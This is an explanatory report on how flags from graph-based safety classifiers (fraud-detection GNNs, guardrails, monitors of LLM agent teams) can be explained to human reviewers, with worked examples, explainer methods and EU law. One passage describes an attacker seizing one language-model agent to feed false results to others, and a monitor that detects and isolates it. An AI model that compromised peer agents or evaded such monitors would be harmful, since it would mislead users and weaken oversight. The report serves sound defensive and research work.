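# Explaining the flags of graph-based safety classifiers to human reviewers

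## What graph-based safety classifiers do and what explaining a flag means

A safety classifier is a program that gives a risk score to an item, such as a payment, an account or a chatbot's answer, and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Many classifiers compute the score from the item's own data alone. A graph-based classifier also uses the item's connections, such as which other accounts have paid with the same card, which agents sent their output to a given agent, or which policy rules apply once certain facts hold. Researchers have built such classifiers to detect fraud and money laundering, check language models' answers, and find compromised members in teams of AI agents.

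Flags are often wrong, and a mistaken one can block an honest customer. *xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier for transactions on the marketplace eBay. At a setting that caught about a tenth of all frauds, one in three of the transactions it flagged was fraudulent. Reviewers therefore have to check flags one at a time and confirm, overturn or escalate each. An auditor judges the classifier itself, usually from many flags. A score of 0.85 alone is little help to a reviewer, because either a stolen card or a shared office address could have produced it.

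### Three kinds of graph

A graph consists of nodes, which represent things, and links, which represent relations between pairs of things. Both can have features, which are facts in the form of numbers. A node's features might include the amount of a payment, the age of an account, or a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of a message. A link's features might include the date and currency of a transfer.

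In a graph of entities, the nodes are the people and objects that take part in some activity. The eBay graph has five types of node: transactions, payment tokens (such as credit cards), email addresses, shipping addresses and buyers. Rao and colleagues linked each transaction to the nodes of other types that it involved, and their largest graph had 1.1 billion nodes and 3.7 billion links. Only the transactions have features of their own. The cards and addresses matter because they connect separate transactions. A stolen card connects the owner's honest purchases with the thief's, and a warehouse address can connect several frauds with different buyers and cards.

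In a graph of messages, the nodes are senders, such as users on a social platform, and the links show who receives whose output. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a graph for language-model agents that solve a task together. An attacker who gains control of one agent can feed false intermediate results to the rest. The classifier therefore compares each agent's output with the average of the whole conversation and gives a high anomaly score to an agent whose output differs greatly from that average. The system then cuts the links of the high-scoring agents, so their messages no longer reach the others.

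The nodes in a graph of rules are statements. A predicate is a statement about the case that can be true or false, such as "the user asks for help with a cyberattack", and policy clauses connect predicates to conclusions. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail in which one clause marks an answer as unsafe if the request concerns cyber abuse and the answer gives steps to follow. Another clause marks a needless refusal if the model declined to help a user who spoke figuratively. A language model estimates the probability of each predicate in the case at hand, a step known as grounding, and a logic program calculates the probability of each violation. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a system that extracts rules from policy documents and checks the actions of web-browsing agents against them. The system outputs a safety flag, a list of the violated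 rules and a written explanation.

### How the reason can lie several links away

The path from facts to flag is fairly easy to follow in a graph of rules. Graphs of entities and messages are harder, because the classifier is usually a graph neural network (GNN), a model that computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. The representation is a list of numbers, written h. At the start, h holds the node's features. The GNN then carries out a fixed number of rounds of message passing, and in each round every node u gets a new representation:

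new h(u) = update( old h(u), aggregate( old h(v) for every neighbour v of u ) )

The aggregate step combines the neighbours' numbers into one list, for instance by averaging them, and the order of the neighbours makes no difference. The update step combines this list with the node's own numbers, using a function the GNN learned in training. After the last round, a final layer turns the node's representation into a score.

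Information travels one link per round, as a small example shows. An account and a banned account have used the same card, so the three nodes form a chain with the card in the middle. Each node's representation is a single number, which starts at 1 for the banned account and 0 for the other two. In each round, a node's new number is half its own number plus half the average of its neighbours' numbers. In the first round the card rises to 0.25, because one of its two neighbours is at 1. The account stays at 0, because its only neighbour, the card, was at 0 when the round began. In the second round the account rises to 0.125, so the ban now affects it from two links away.

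When a GNN with L rounds scores a node, it can use only the part of the graph within L links of that node, called the node's receptive field. In a line of nodes, for example, a GNN with one round scores the node at the end from that node and its one neighbour, however long the line is (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025, *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*).

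Now take an invented marketplace account, account A. The classifier gives it a score of 0.85, and the threshold is 0.5. Account A has three links:

- a card that it shares with a banned account, B;
- a device that it shares with another banned account, C;
- an ordinary address.

The bans are features of B and C, which are both two links from A. If cards and devices have no features of their own, as at eBay, a GNN needs at least two rounds to use the bans. The reason for the flag may then lie at nodes that are not directly linked to account A.

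An explanation that covers only A's own features would miss this. One fraud study, *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026), explains a GNN's scores through the 445 data columns of each transaction while holding the neighbours' messages fixed, and states that the analysis "does not explain what the graph structure contributes". For a reviewer of account A, most of the evidence is in the graph structure. Explanations of GNNs therefore usually take the form of a subgraph, a selection of nodes and links, as the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out.

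The receptive field also limits what can count as a reason for a flag. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) trained GNNs on synthetic bank transfers with known laundering rings. For each type of ring, they sampled five illicit transfers and measured how much of the ring lay within the model's reach. All of it did for "fan-in" rings, where many accounts pay into one, but an average of only 24.41% did for "stack" rings, where money moves through successive layers of accounts. As a result, the explanations were worse for stack rings. With the best model, they overlapped with the reachable part of the ring by 4.09%, compared with 34.76% for fan-in rings. A better explainer could not have recovered the layers outside the model's reach, because they had no influence on the score. An investigator has to look for those layers by other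 means, even though they may be why the transfer is criminal.

### Where explanations come from

A post-hoc explainer is a separate procedure that explains a classifier after its training. Many explainers remove or weaken parts of the graph, run the classifier again and record how the score changes. For account A, an explainer might delete the link to the card and see how far the score falls from 0.85. This gives each node or link an importance score, and a cut-off turns these scores into a subgraph. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes factual methods, which look for the parts that produced the prediction, from counterfactual methods, which look for the smallest change that would alter it. An organisation can add a post-hoc explainer to a classifier already in use, but the explanation is an estimate, made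 from outside the classifier, of what the classifier did.

A self-explainable GNN produces its explanation as a step in computing the score. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) write this design as f(G) = g(e(G)) in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. The extractor e selects a subgraph of the graph G, and the classifier g computes the prediction from that subgraph. For account A, the extractor might keep the card, the device and the two banned accounts and drop the address. The subgraph can fail to show the reasons for the score even though g receives nothing else, because the extractor can encode the answer in its choice of nodes.

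A rule trace records which predicates and rules led to a flag, with their probabilities. Chatterji and colleagues print one for a case in which a language model refused to answer a question about how to blow up a balloon. The trace gives a probability of 0.867 that the model refused and 0.621 that the context was harmless. From these it derives a probability of 0.539 that the refusal was needless, just above the threshold of 0.5. A reviewer can check each of these numbers against the conversation. The trace shows exactly how the rules were applied, but it doesn't explain why the language model that estimated the probability of a harmless context gave 0.621 rather than 0.9.

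### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model relied on. Researchers usually split it into two tests, sufficiency and necessity. An explanation is sufficient if keeping the highlighted evidence preserves the flag, whatever happens to the rest of the graph. It is necessary if removing that evidence changes the flag. Suppose either the card or the device would be enough to flag account A. The card alone is then a sufficient explanation but not a necessary one, because the device would still trigger the flag without it. The card and the device together are both sufficient and necessary.

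Whether an explanation is necessary depends on what counts as a change in the model's output. In their 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly necessary only if every change to it alters the output. If the output is the flag, the pair of card and device fails this test, because deleting the card alone leaves the flag in place. If the output is the score, the pair may pass, because the score may well drop from 0.85 even though it stays above 0.5. Practical measures therefore treat necessity as a matter of degree. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), the degree of necessity grows with the number of changes to the explanation that alter the prediction, and reaches 1 when all of them do. A larger subgraph is more likely to be sufficient but less likely to be necessary, so Azzolin and colleagues combine the two measures in a harmonic mean, which stays close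 to the lower value.

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect the reason to be. Researchers measure it by comparing the explanation with a known pattern or with human annotations. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) treats plausibility separately from faithfulness and could measure it on only two of its datasets, because the others had no known correct explanation. Usage varies. Shahbazi and colleagues use the term "faithfulness" when they compare explanations with the laundering rings in their data, but that comparison measures plausibility.

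High plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness, as a result from eBay illustrates. Rao and colleagues had people rate the importance of the links around 41 transactions, then compared the five top-rated links with the five that a post-hoc explainer ranked highest. The agreement was 44.5%, against 12.7% for random weights. A simple measure of how central each link is in the network agreed with people slightly better, at 46.9%. That measure depends only on the graph's shape and would be the same for any classifier, so it cannot show what this one relied on.

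Usefulness is how much an explanation improves the reviewer's decisions or speed. *FRACTION* (2026), a system that writes explanations for fraud labels, partly treats usefulness as a separate quality by grading explanations separately for faithfulness, grounding in the graph and helpfulness. A language model gives these grades, and their correlation with human grades was 0.72 on one dataset and 0.46 on another. Even if the correlation were perfect, the grades would only measure how much people like the text. Comparing reviewers' decisions and speed on real or realistic cases, with and without the explanation, would show whether it is useful.

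An explanation can be faithful without being plausible or useful to the reviewer. Suppose that Account A's score depends on the card and the device, and the explanation gives only two internal node numbers and their weights. The explanation is faithful, but the reviewer cannot tell what the numbers refer to, and so can neither find it plausible nor use it. Azzolin and colleagues prove a stronger result for GNNs whose output reflects every difference within the receptive field. A perfectly faithful explanation of such a model is uninformative because it has to include the entire receptive field.

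Another explanation might cite the address and add that past frauds came from the same district. Many reviewers would find this believable, but it is unfaithful because the address had no effect on the score. It does harm if the reviewer looks into the address, finds nothing wrong and overturns a correct flag.

Finally, suppose the explanation includes the fact that the marketplace lifted the ban on account B this morning after an appeal. This statement is unfaithful because the classifier had no record of the appeal. It is also implausible as a reason for the flag because it counts against the flag, but it may still be the most useful fact in the file for the reviewer.

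## Deciding what a reviewer needs from an explanation

People read explanations of flags for different purposes, so an explanation that helps one reader may be useless to another. The reviewer of account A has to decide whether to suspend it. If the marketplace suspends it, someone must give the account holder reasons, and someone may later have to hear an appeal. An auditor wants to know whether the classifier works well in general.

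### Four tasks

To decide one case, a reviewer needs the facts for and against the flag, including facts that arrived after the classifier ran, such as the lifted ban on account B. A reviewer who sees only incriminating links has to think of innocent reasons for them without help, often in a few minutes. Reviewers usually have access to internal records, so the explanation can name other accounts and cards and point to the entries that mention them.

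The account holder needs a different explanation from the reviewer. They can't open the marketplace's records and probably don't care how a GNN works. They need to know what the marketplace decided, on which facts, under which rule, and how to contest it. The writer can't simply copy the reviewer's file, because it contains information about the owners of accounts B and C, and fraudsters might learn from it what to avoid.

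Whoever hears an appeal needs the evidence as it stood at the time of the decision and as it stands now. Graphs change as bans end and new accounts start using old addresses, so an explanation generated on the day of the appeal may describe different neighbours and a different score. The marketplace therefore has to save the relevant part of the graph, the version of the model and the first reviewer's reasons. Those reasons have to be specific enough for the account holder to answer. Someone who bought a phone second-hand in March can answer the claim that a banned user logged in on it in January, but cannot answer a claim of "suspicious connections".

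An auditor needs explanations in a uniform format to count, for example, how often a shared address drives a flag. Faithfulness matters most to an auditor, and an explanation full of internal node numbers may work well. Auditors also need to see cases that the classifier failed to flag, which explanations of flags don't cover.

### Why the model raised the flag and whether the case breaks the policy

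An explanation of why the model flagged an account describes a computation, but a reviewer has to decide whether someone's actions broke a rule. Suppose the marketplace's policy forbids anyone with a banned account from using another one, and the classifier flagged account A because it shares a card with banned account B and a device with banned account C. Account A breaks the policy only if the person behind it also holds B or C. But a family may share one card, or the owner of C may have sold the device. The owner of B may even have stolen the card from the owner of A, who would then be a victim. The subgraph looks the same in all these cases, so even a perfectly faithful subgraph explanation can't show whether account A breaks the policy.

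An explanation can also answer the policy question and leave the model's reasons unknown. *Towards Automated Evaluation of Explanations in Graph Neural Networks* (BK, Ganesan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from outside safety work. A GNN uses a graph of people to predict that Ellen DeGeneres and Portia de Rossi are spouses, and the system supports the prediction with a news sentence about their wedding. The sentence practically confirms the prediction, but it came from a separate text search, so it is no evidence of why the GNN made the prediction. The system also displays a path in the graph that links DeGeneres to de Rossi through Heidi Montag, Kelly Cutrone and Michael Jackson, but the path gives a reader no reason to think the two women are married.

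The two questions differ greatly in graphs of messages. Pan and colleagues' monitor may flag an agent that an attacker controls, or an honest agent whose output is unusual because it has noticed the other agents' mistake. An explanation that points to the unusual message is faithful in both cases, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the message is wrong.

With a graph of rules, explaining how the classifier reached a result comes closer to explaining how the content broke the policy, because the classifier uses the policy's own terms. When Chatterji and colleagues' guardrail flags a needless refusal, its trace shows both the steps that led to the flag and the clause the answer broke. The trace can still be wrong about the violation if an engineer mistranslated the written policy into logic or the language model assigned a predicate the wrong value.

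Reviewers who confuse why the model flagged an account with whether the account broke the policy can make two kinds of mistake. They may treat the reasons for the flag as proof of a breach and confirm too many flags. They may also find those reasons weak and overturn the flag on an account that does break the policy, but in a way the model did not detect.

### Criteria for an interpretable explanation

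BK and colleagues argue that subgraph explanations "are usually hard for end users to understand", and that even developers struggle to determine which ones are acceptable. Some explainers score each link separately, so the result may be disconnected pieces that don't form a coherent explanation. A person who knows the field well may fill in a missing step without noticing, while a newcomer finds the same explanation indecipherable. The researchers base their argument on experience with industrial applications, and their short workshop paper reports no experiment with users. Their argument is a reason to test subgraphs on reviewers before relying on them, but it can't show how often reviewers fail to understand them.

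As a remedy, BK and colleagues propose supporting a prediction with important features, paths between the nodes, passages of text and similar past examples. The idea comes from the courtroom, where a strong circumstantial case consists of several facts that anyone can verify, none of which would be enough alone. They also suggest translating an explanation into logical statements, so that a program can check whether the prediction follows from them and from general rules supplied by an expert. Circumstantial facts strengthen each other only if they are reasonably independent, which they may not be in fraud cases. If accounts B and C belong to members of the same household as account A, the shared card and the shared device may have a single innocent cause.

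Five criteria follow from the reviewer's task, and an organisation can test each of them.

An interpretable explanation names evidence that the reviewer can check outside the model. A reviewer can check "Accounts A and B both paid with the card ending in 4417" against payment records, but can't check "high-risk neighbourhood", because that term is defined only within the model. A team can test an explanation by giving it to someone who has access to the records but not to the classifier, and counting how many of its statements that person can verify.

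A good explanation also ties the evidence to a policy clause. Most clauses have several parts, and the evidence may support only some of them. For example, the rule against returning after a ban requires that an earlier account was banned and that the same person now uses another one. The links to accounts B and C support the first part strongly and the second only weakly. A good explanation lists the parts for which there is no evidence. Two reviewers can test the explanation by separately matching each piece of evidence to a part of the clause and comparing their answers.

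The explanation has to be short enough to read in the time a reviewer normally has for a case. To test this, reviewers can look at it for that long, put it away, and then state the main reasons for the flag and the records they would check next. If many can't, the explanation is too long or too complicated. A short explanation may leave out parts of the receptive field that affected the score, so it should include the score the classifier gives when run on only the displayed evidence. The reviewer can then judge how much is missing.

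A reviewer also needs to know what would have changed the outcome. If an account's score would stay above the threshold without its link to a payment card, a convincing innocent explanation for that link isn't enough to dismiss the flag. Engineers can test whether a change would have altered the outcome by making it and running the classifier again. The explanation should use changes that could happen or turn out to be true, such as a ban ending or two devices having been matched by mistake. A reviewer can't investigate "if node 5,112 had a lower value", even though engineers can test it.

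Finally, the reviewer needs to know how uncertain the flag and its explanation are. A score of 0.85 means an 85% chance of fraud only if about 85% of past flags with that score were correct. The share of similar past flags that were correct is easier to interpret, and engineers can check it against later cases. The evidence may also be unreliable, for instance if the software that recognises devices sometimes confuses two phones of the same model. The explainer can add further uncertainty. BK and colleagues criticise SubgraphX, a method that searches for influential connected subgraphs, because its explanations vary with the steps its search considers. Running the explainer several times shows which links appear every time.

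An explanation that meets these criteria still needs separate tests of its faithfulness and usefulness.

### What European law requires

European Union law contains several duties to give reasons, and they answer different questions. Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is mainly about the policy question. It covers hosting services, which store information for their users, and so applies to social platforms and online marketplaces. A provider must send the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes content, stops payments or suspends an account because information from the user is illegal or breaks the terms of service. The statement has to contain:

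- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the information falls under it;
- whether automated means played a part in detecting the content or taking the decision;
- how the user can contest the decision.

A provider can meet these requirements without explaining how a classifier produced its score. "Our systems detected unusual activity" would not be enough, since it gives neither a specific fact nor a ground. Deceptive commercial content in high volumes is exempt, which covers much spam. It is debatable whether the article applies to a suspension based only on a shared card. It more clearly applies if the account holder falsely declared at registration that they had never been banned.

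Article 20 of the same act requires online platforms, other than those run by small companies, to let users appeal a decision for at least six months after it is made. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of these complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone, so rerunning the classifier is not enough.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to requiring the reasons for a model's output. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible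 explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not suffice. For profiling of this kind, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is also what the criterion on changed outcomes covers.

The explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which matters for a flag that depends on accounts B and C.

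This right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a reviewer is involved, though the involvement probably has to be real. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts the SCHUFA judgment of 2023, in which the Court treated a credit score calculated by one company as an automated decision in itself where another company "draws strongly" on it. The judgment doesn't settle what happens when a company's own reviewers confirm nearly every flag, but similar reasoning could apply.

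The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the reviewer and for the person affected, both limited to "high-risk" systems. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe a type of explanation. *Article 86* (European Commission) lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers some of both questions, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

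The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. But Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on it before the classification rules apply.

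Many of the classifiers in this field will remain outside these rules even then. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Under recital 58, an introductory passage of the Act on the same site, systems that EU law provides for detecting fraud in financial services should likewise not count as high-risk. The annex has no entry for content moderation, banks' money-laundering checks or the security of marketplace accounts. The classifier that flagged account A therefore falls under no entry and doesn't need the fraud exception.

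Fraud detection has no general exemption, though. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance treats a system that flags sickness benefit applications as high-risk, even though a human case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. It does so because a flag can itself lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension. The law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* adds that the exception does not extend to systems that price life and health insurance. A money laundering classifier may also become high-risk if the police use it, since Annex III covers systems that evaluate evidence or profile people in criminal investigations.

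### A specification for account A

The form below applies the criteria to account A. The records, dates and numbers are invented, and so is clause 4.2, which forbids anyone with a banned account from using another. The reviewer receives the headings on the left and the entries on the right, and the marketplace saves a copy in case of an appeal.

| Part of the explanation | What the reviewer of account A receives |
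|---|---|
| Question to decide | Does the person using account A also hold a banned account, contrary to clause 4.2? |
| Flag | Score 0.85, threshold 0.5, from data at 06:00 on 3 March. Reviewers confirmed 124 of the last 200 flags with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 (62%). |
| Evidence the model relied on | Accounts A and B paid with the card ending in 4417 (payment records P1 and P2). Accounts A and C logged in on device D7 (login records L1 and L2). The score is 0.81 when the model sees only this evidence. |
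| What would change the flag | Without the card the score is 0.71, and without the device 0.66. Without both it is 0.18, and the flag disappears. Removing the address makes no difference. |
| News since the flag | The marketplace lifted the ban on account B at 08:30 after an appeal. The model did not have this information. With the ban removed, the score is 0.72. |
| Support for clause 4.2 | Account C is still banned. Account B is not, so the shared card no longer supports a breach. No record shows that one person uses both A and C. |
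| Other possible causes | A shared household, or a second-hand device. |
| Uncertainty | Device matching is wrong in about 1 case in 50. The card and the device appeared in all five runs of the explainer. The model cannot use anything more than two links from account A. |
| Next check | Compare the login dates on device D7. If account C stopped before account A began, a sale is plausible. If they alternate on the same days, shared use is more likely, by one person or by a household. |
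| Decision | Confirm, overturn or escalate. The reviewer writes the reason in their own words and lists the records that support it. |

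## Finding the links behind a flag in a graph of entities

Before engineers can fill in a form like the one for account A, they have to find out which links raised the score. Several kinds of post-hoc explainer can identify these links, but they can produce different results for the same flag even when each works perfectly.

The differences are easy to calculate in a smaller version of the case. Suppose a classifier simpler than the one behind the form gives account A the scores below, again with a threshold of 0.5.

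| Links of account A that the classifier receives | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Card only | 0.80 |
| Device only | 0.80 |
| Card and device | 0.85 |

The address adds nothing to the score in any row. Removing the card means deleting account A's link to it, which also cuts off the banned account B on the other side of the card. When either piece of evidence is present, adding the other raises the score by only 0.05.

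### Deleting links

The most direct method is to delete links and run the classifier again. An engineer first deletes one link at a time. If the flag remains each time, the engineer tries pairs, then sets of three, until the score falls below the threshold. The smallest set that lifts the flag is a counterfactual explanation. For account A, deleting either the card or the device alone leaves a score of 0.80, while deleting both lowers it to 0.10. The engineer can then tell reviewers, in terms any of them can follow, that removing both the card and the device would lift the flag, but removing only one would not.

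If an engineer stops after the single deletions, each link seems to contribute only 0.05 to the score, although the two together account for 0.75. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, motivate their explainer with the idea that a link is important if removing it changes the prediction dramatically, and irrelevant otherwise. By that rule, nothing would have caused the flag on account A.

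Testing larger sets of links soon takes too long. A receptive field with 30 links has 30 single deletions, 435 pairs, 4,060 sets of three and more than a billion sets in all. A faster search deletes the link with the largest effect, then the next, and so on. This can fail when three or more links would each be enough for a flag, because the early deletions may not change the score, leaving no basis for choosing the next link. Deletion can also produce a graph unlike any in the training data, such as an active buyer with no means of payment, and the classifier's score for such a graph may be unreliable.

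### Dividing the score with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In a graph, the links can be the players and the score the winnings. Akkas and Azad (2024), in *GNNShap*, use this formula for the value φ of link i among n links:

φ(i) = sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

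Here f(S) is the score when the classifier receives only the links in S, and |S| is the number of links in S. The second bracket is the amount link i adds to the score when it joins S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the links in which exactly the links in S come before i. A link's Shapley value is therefore the average amount it adds to the score when the links join the graph one by one in a random order.

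In half of all orders, the card joins before the device and raises the score from 0.10 to 0.80, a gain of 0.70. In the other half, it joins after the device and adds 0.05. Its average gain is (0.70 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.375. The device gets the same value and the address gets 0. The three values sum to 0.75, the difference between the score with all links and the score with none.

The values depend on what counts as a player. The path from account A to account B has two links, A to card and card to B, and each is useful to the classifier only with the other. If each link is a separate player, the card's value of 0.375 splits into 0.1875 for each link. A reviewer should therefore see one value for each card or device, rather than one for each link in the database.

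A link can also have a negative Shapley value, which means that it lowers the predicted probability (*Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference*, 2025). A reviewer needs to see such links because they are the model's evidence in the account holder's favour. Akkas and Azad rank links by absolute value, so a display that uses their ranking has to restore the signs.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of n links. Practical methods run the classifier on a sample of sets and fit a simple model in which each link adds a fixed amount to the score. That amount is the link's estimated Shapley value. *GraphSVX* (2021) describes an explainer of this type and proves that it gives exact values if it uses every set. Akkas and Azad criticise it for sampling mainly very small and very large sets. Their own method samples sets of every size,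 which matters in cases such as when a flag appears only when about half or more of the suspicious links are present.

To save time, Akkas and Azad also leave out links that lie close to the flagged node but can't pass a message to it in the available number of rounds. This removed an average of 78 links per case on Cora, a standard test graph. They skip sets that leave the flagged node without any incoming link, which saves about a fifth of the runs, and process many other sets in parallel. They report that their method is about ten times as fast as earlier Shapley explainers. With 30 links there are more than a billion possible sets, and an example in their paper uses 25,000 of them. They acknowledge that sampling doesn't guarantee accuracy.

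### Learning which links to keep

GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name, weakens links gradually instead of deleting them. It works as follows:

1. Take the receptive field of the flagged node and give every link a weight between 0 and 1, usually starting from random values. These weights are the "mask".
2. Multiply each link by its weight and run the trained classifier on the weakened graph.
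3. Calculate a loss, which is high if the original prediction has become less likely or if the weights are large.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, drop the links with low weights and show the rest.

The formal objective is to find the subgraph G_S with the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

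maximise MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The classifier doesn't change during the explanation, so H(Y) is constant, and the best subgraph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction when the classifier receives nothing else. No program can try every subgraph, which is why the method uses weights between 0 and 1 that it can adjust step by step. For a flag, the loss in step 3 is roughly

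−log P(flag | weighted graph) + λ × (sum of the weights)

where λ sets the penalty for size. Ying and colleagues add a term that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. They also learn a second mask for the features of nodes. When this mask hides a feature, the method fills in values drawn from the data and not zero, since zero may itself be informative, as with an account that is zero days old.

The size penalty determines which links GNNExplainer returns for account A. With natural logarithms, the first term of the loss is 0.163 if the mask keeps both links, 0.223 if it keeps only one and 2.303 if it keeps neither. Keeping the second link improves the fit by only 0.061, so if the penalty per link is larger than that (but below about 2.08), the lowest loss comes from keeping a single link. The card and the device fit equally well, so which one appears may depend on the random starting weights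 and change between runs. Any penalty removes the address. The weights can also settle at intermediate values, because the search finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one.

A mask with only the card in it is correct, since the card alone sustains the flag. It is also risky, because the reviewer may find an innocent explanation for the card and overturn the flag without learning about the device. Links that lower the score get low weights too, so the explanation leaves out any evidence in the account's favour.

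GNNExplainer needs a new optimisation for each flag, often with a hundred or more runs of the classifier. PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, moves most of this work to a single training phase. A second neural network receives the GNN's representations of the two ends of a link and of the flagged node, and outputs the probability that the link belongs in the explanation. During training, the method draws random subgraphs according to these probabilities, runs the classifier on them, and adjusts the second network to bring the classifier's predictions closer to those it made on the full graph. It does this for many cases together. After training, explaining a new flag takes one pass through the second network.

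In Luo and colleagues' tests, PGExplainer was up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer on new cases, not counting its training time. It gives the same answer each time but explains only links, not features. Engineers have to retrain it whenever they retrain the classifier, because it uses the classifier's internal representations. It may also explain a new type of fraud badly, since it learned to explain from older cases. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a related method, GraphMask, which learns which messages between nodes the classifier doesn't need.

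Luo and colleagues also report that PGExplainer is more accurate than GNNExplainer, but the comparison depends on what counts as a right answer. Both teams tested their methods on molecules, some of which cause mutations. GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings along with certain chemical groups. Ying and colleagues counted the rings as a success, while Luo and colleagues counted them as a mistake because harmless molecules often contain them too. Neither judgment shows whether the classifier used the rings.

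### Reading attention weights as importance

Some GNNs calculate attention weights while they compute the score. In the aggregate step, the GNN gives each neighbour a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the neighbours' numbers in those proportions. Engineers may be tempted to present the weights as an explanation because they are available without further runs. Each link gets a weight in each round, and often several, which engineers usually average.

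A share measures how much of a neighbour's message goes into the mixture, but not how that message affects the score. For example, account A's shares could be 0.3 for the card, 0.3 for the device and 0.4 for the address, but the address would have no effect on the score if later steps of the calculation cancelled out its contribution. If an account has only one neighbour and the GNN divides attention only among neighbours, that neighbour gets a share of 1 however little it affects the score.

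Ying and colleagues also object that an attention weight is the same whichever node's prediction is under review. The link between the card and account B has one weight in a given round, even if it is crucial to account A's score and irrelevant to another account's. In a graph with loops, a node can also be both a direct neighbour and two links away, so it is unclear which round's weight to use.

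### One flag, several correct answers

The table shows what each method gives for account A and which question from a reviewer it can answer.

| Method | Answer for account A | Work for each flag | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one link | Card and device: a drop of 0.05 each. Address: none. | One run per link | How far does the score fall if this link is a mistake? |
| Deleting sets of links | Only removing both card and device lifts the flag. | Grows rapidly with the size of the sets | What would have to be wrong for the flag to disappear? |
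| Keeping one link | The card alone gives 0.80, and so does the device. | One run per link | Is this link enough for a flag? |
| Shapley values | Card 0.375, device 0.375, address 0 | All sets, or a sample of often thousands | How much of the score does each link account for? |
| GNNExplainer | The card, the device or both, depending on the penalty and the starting weights | Often a hundred runs or more | Which few records should I open first? |
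| PGExplainer | A similar subgraph, identical each time | One pass, after training | Which records should I open first, when there are many flags? |
| Attention weights | Shares that add up to 1, possibly with a large one for the address | None | None without further tests |

The answers from deletion, keeping and Shapley values are all correct for the same four scores, but they differ because they compare different pairs of graphs. Deleting the card compares the full graph with one that still contains the device, which keeps the score high. Keeping only the card compares a graph containing just the card with an empty graph, so nothing else keeps the score high. The Shapley value averages the two comparisons.

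Reviewers make mistakes when they use the answer to one question to answer another. A reviewer who sees a Shapley value of 0.375 for the card may subtract it from the account's score of 0.85, get 0.475, and conclude that the account would fall below the threshold without the card. The account's actual score without the card is 0.80.

Shapley values can even be identical in two cases that call for opposite decisions. Suppose another account's card and device raise the score only in combination, so that it is 0.10 with neither or one of them and 0.85 with both. In a random order, each link adds 0 if it comes first and 0.75 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is again 0.375. But an innocent explanation for the card would remove the flag from this account and not from account A.

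A reviewer deciding whether to confirm or overturn one flag most needs to see how deleting links changes the classifier's output. Shapley values are better for someone comparing many flags, because they always add up to the same total and give equal credit to links that have the same effect.

### Comparisons with human ratings and known patterns

The eBay study by Rao and colleagues was one of the first to compare a GNN explainer's output with human judgement, and is now mainly of historical interest. In the comparison described earlier, GNNExplainer's output matched human judgement slightly less often than a measure of each link's centrality in the network did.

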